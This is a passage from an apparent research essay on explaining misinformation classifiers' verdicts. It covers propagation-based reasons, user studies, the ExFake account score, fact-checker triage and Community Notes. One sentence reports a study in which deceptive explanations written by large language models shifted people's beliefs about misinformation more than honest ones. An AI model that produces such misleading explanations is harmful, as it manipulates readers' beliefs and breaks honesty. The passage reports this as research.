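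The 85 per cent for explanations in agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because to do that well, people must mostly have seen explanations that pointed to the right answer. Across all the claims that Gong and colleagues put through GPT-4o, the model's own verdict was right only 44 per cent of the time when its two explanations agreed, and 87 per cent when they conflicted. Unless the paper has swapped these two figures, readers would find the explanations most convincing in the cases where the model was most often wrong.

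Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Showing people how a story spread

None of these experiments tested a reason based on the shape or timing of a cascade, and no published controlled experiment appears to have done so. Gong and colleagues' "social" explanations describe the speaker's job, party and record, and the setting of the claim, because their data contained no record of sharing. Seo and colleagues' bar for user comments comes closest, but the researchers invented the comments and the scores, and always showed the bar next to two others. Lourenço and colleagues wrote the sentence "Users who retweet tend to spread misinformation" as their own interpretation of two features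 that mu2X had selected, and they left tests with people for later.

The closest study with real people did not use a classifier. Zade, Woodruff and colleagues (2023), in *Tweet Trajectory and AMPS-based Contextual Cues can Help Users Identify Misinformation*, redesigned what users see when they are about to repost a tweet. Twitter showed little beyond the author and the like and reply counts. The new design showed three accounts along the tweet's path: the one that wrote it, the one that made it popular, and the friend whose activity brought it into the user's feed. A card for each account gave details such as its followers, the hashtags it had used in the past four weeks, the accounts it had reposted, and the ages of the accounts that had reposted it.

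The researchers adapted the design to the Twitter feeds of 21 people with varied political views and interviewed them. The path made some of them question their trust in a popular account with no expertise, or in an online friend they hardly knew. The cards helped people notice when an account's recent activity did not match its stated purpose. The results are promising, but the study did not measure whether people became better at telling true tweets from false ones.

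For Eastmere, the path might run from a new account, through a celebrity with no connection to the town, to a cousin. A reader could understand this without knowing any averages, and it would give them a good reason to look for a local source. The path also depends less on cascade reconstruction than a claim about depth does, since it does not need every link in the tree. But it can cast suspicion on people by association. The cards are meant to reveal four kinds of behaviour, and one is being "situated" near problematic accounts, for example by following them, which journalists and researchers do for their work.

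Earlier tools served investigators. *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails* (2014) describes an interface that shows a rumour's spread as a network. Clicking on an account brings up its profile and its tweets about the rumour. For a false report of a plane crash at sea, the display picked out a user who had spread the rumour and an account that had denied it. Fewer people reposted the denial, but it convinced many of those who saw it. The interface was useful because it led the investigator to a tweet that addressed the claim. Zade and colleagues consider such tools better suited to journalists than to everyday users.

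Reasons based on how a story spread could also mislead readers in a way that word highlights don't, because people may take sharing as a recommendation. Gong and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Avram and colleagues, which found that seeing counts of likes and shares made people more vulnerable to misinformation. A note that thousands of people had reshared a story might therefore make the story more believable, even under a "fake" label.

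An experiment could settle much of this. One group would see only the classifier's verdicts, a second would also see reasons based on how each story spread, and a third would see the verdicts with a reply that cites evidence. A quarter of the verdicts would be wrong, and the researchers would measure how accurately people judged the stories, separately for right and wrong verdicts. If a reason only made people follow the verdict, their accuracy would rise when the verdict was right and fall when it was wrong.

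### Judging a post by its audience

Even if people could use propagation reasons well, one could object that basing a decision on them is unfair. The resident who posted about the reservoir chose the words but had no control over who reposted them, how quickly, or how new those people's accounts were. Two residents could post the same true sentence and get different verdicts because they have different followers.

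The explanation can also harm people who only shared the story. Gong and colleagues give the example of telling readers that a claim is often shared by users who engage with extremist content. That would reveal what those users read and might label them extremists. They also warn that a system might mark down independent journalists, or outlets from under-represented regions, because they have a limited history of verification.

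A system can judge people this way without telling them. The detector that Amri, Mputu Boleilanga and Aïmeur (2023), in *ExFake*, describe gives each account a legitimacy score:

score = (*M* × *N* + *D* × *E*) / (*N* + *E*)

*N* is the number of the account's past posts that the system has rated, *M* is their average rating out of 100, *D* is the average rating of all posts, and *E* is set to 1. Suppose *D* is 60 and the system has wrongly given a resident's only earlier post a rating of 20. The resident's score is (20 × 1 + 60 × 1) / 2 = 40, which is lower than the 50 that a new account receives, so the error counts against the resident's next post. The explanation shows the user only passages from fact-checks and from the accounts of people or organisations that the post mentions. Those passages are much better evidence about the claim than the score is, but without the score the user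 can't see part of how the system reached its verdict.

The objection is weaker when the output is "check this first" instead of "fake". The post stays up while somebody checks the claim, so a mistake wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time. With Toussaint's ranking, a fact-checker who reviewed 50 cascades would find about 27 fake ones instead of 20. The same ranking would be unacceptable for removing posts, because nearly half of the removals would be wrong.

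Propagation features are best at measuring how far a story is likely to travel, which is also useful for triage. Suppose the Eastmere story has a 30 per cent chance of being false and will probably get another 50,000 views, while a second story has a 60 per cent chance of being false but will get only 2,000. Multiplying each story's chance of being false by its future views gives 15,000 expected views of a false story for Eastmere and 1,200 for the other, so a fact-checker should start with Eastmere.

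This use is close to existing practice. According to *More Than Just Warnings* (2025), fact-checkers use clues such as likes and reposts. Meta has said it finds posts for its fact-checkers partly by how people respond to them and how fast they spread. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2018 algorithm that selects which user-flagged stories go to fact-checkers, with the aim of reducing how many people see false news.

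Triage can still be unfair in whose posts get checked. Suppose two communities each share 1,000 stories, 100 of them false. One community is close-knit, which the program flags as suspicious, so fact-checkers receive 200 of its stories and only 50 from the other. If the selection within each community is no better than random, they will find 20 false stories in the first and 5 in the second. If developers then treat every unchecked story as true, the next classifier will learn that the close-knit community shares four times as many false stories, although the real numbers are equal. Also checking a random sample from each community would reveal the error.

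Triage is also no longer harmless if the platform hides posts while they wait for a check. Hiding a post is a restriction, and in the EU it would probably require a statement of reasons.

### Who gives reasons on platforms now

*More Than Just Warnings* notes that social networks mainly use warning labels to tell people about fact-checks. In Meta's fact-checking programme, the label links to an outside organisation's article explaining what is wrong with the claim. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States and use user-written notes instead, as X does. TikTok began adding user-written notes in the United States the same year.

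X's Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write a note about a post, other volunteers rate it, and X shows the note publicly only if enough people who usually disagree find it helpful. X has required notes to include a source since 2023. The system therefore uses audience ratings only to choose which explanation to show, and the explanation itself has to address the claim.

*Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) lists the reasons that fact-check writers could select on a form for calling a tweet misleading: a factual error, missing context, an unverified claim presented as fact, outdated information, manipulated media, satire, or "other". None of these reasons concerns how the tweet spread.

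Spread would also have been a poor guide to many of these tweets. Those with factual errors got about 22 per cent fewer retweets than tweets the note writers judged not misleading, and those presenting unverified claims as fact got about 26 per cent fewer. Tweets with manipulated media got about 59 per cent more. If X had sent its note writers only the most widely shared tweets, the selection would have favoured manipulated media over factual errors.
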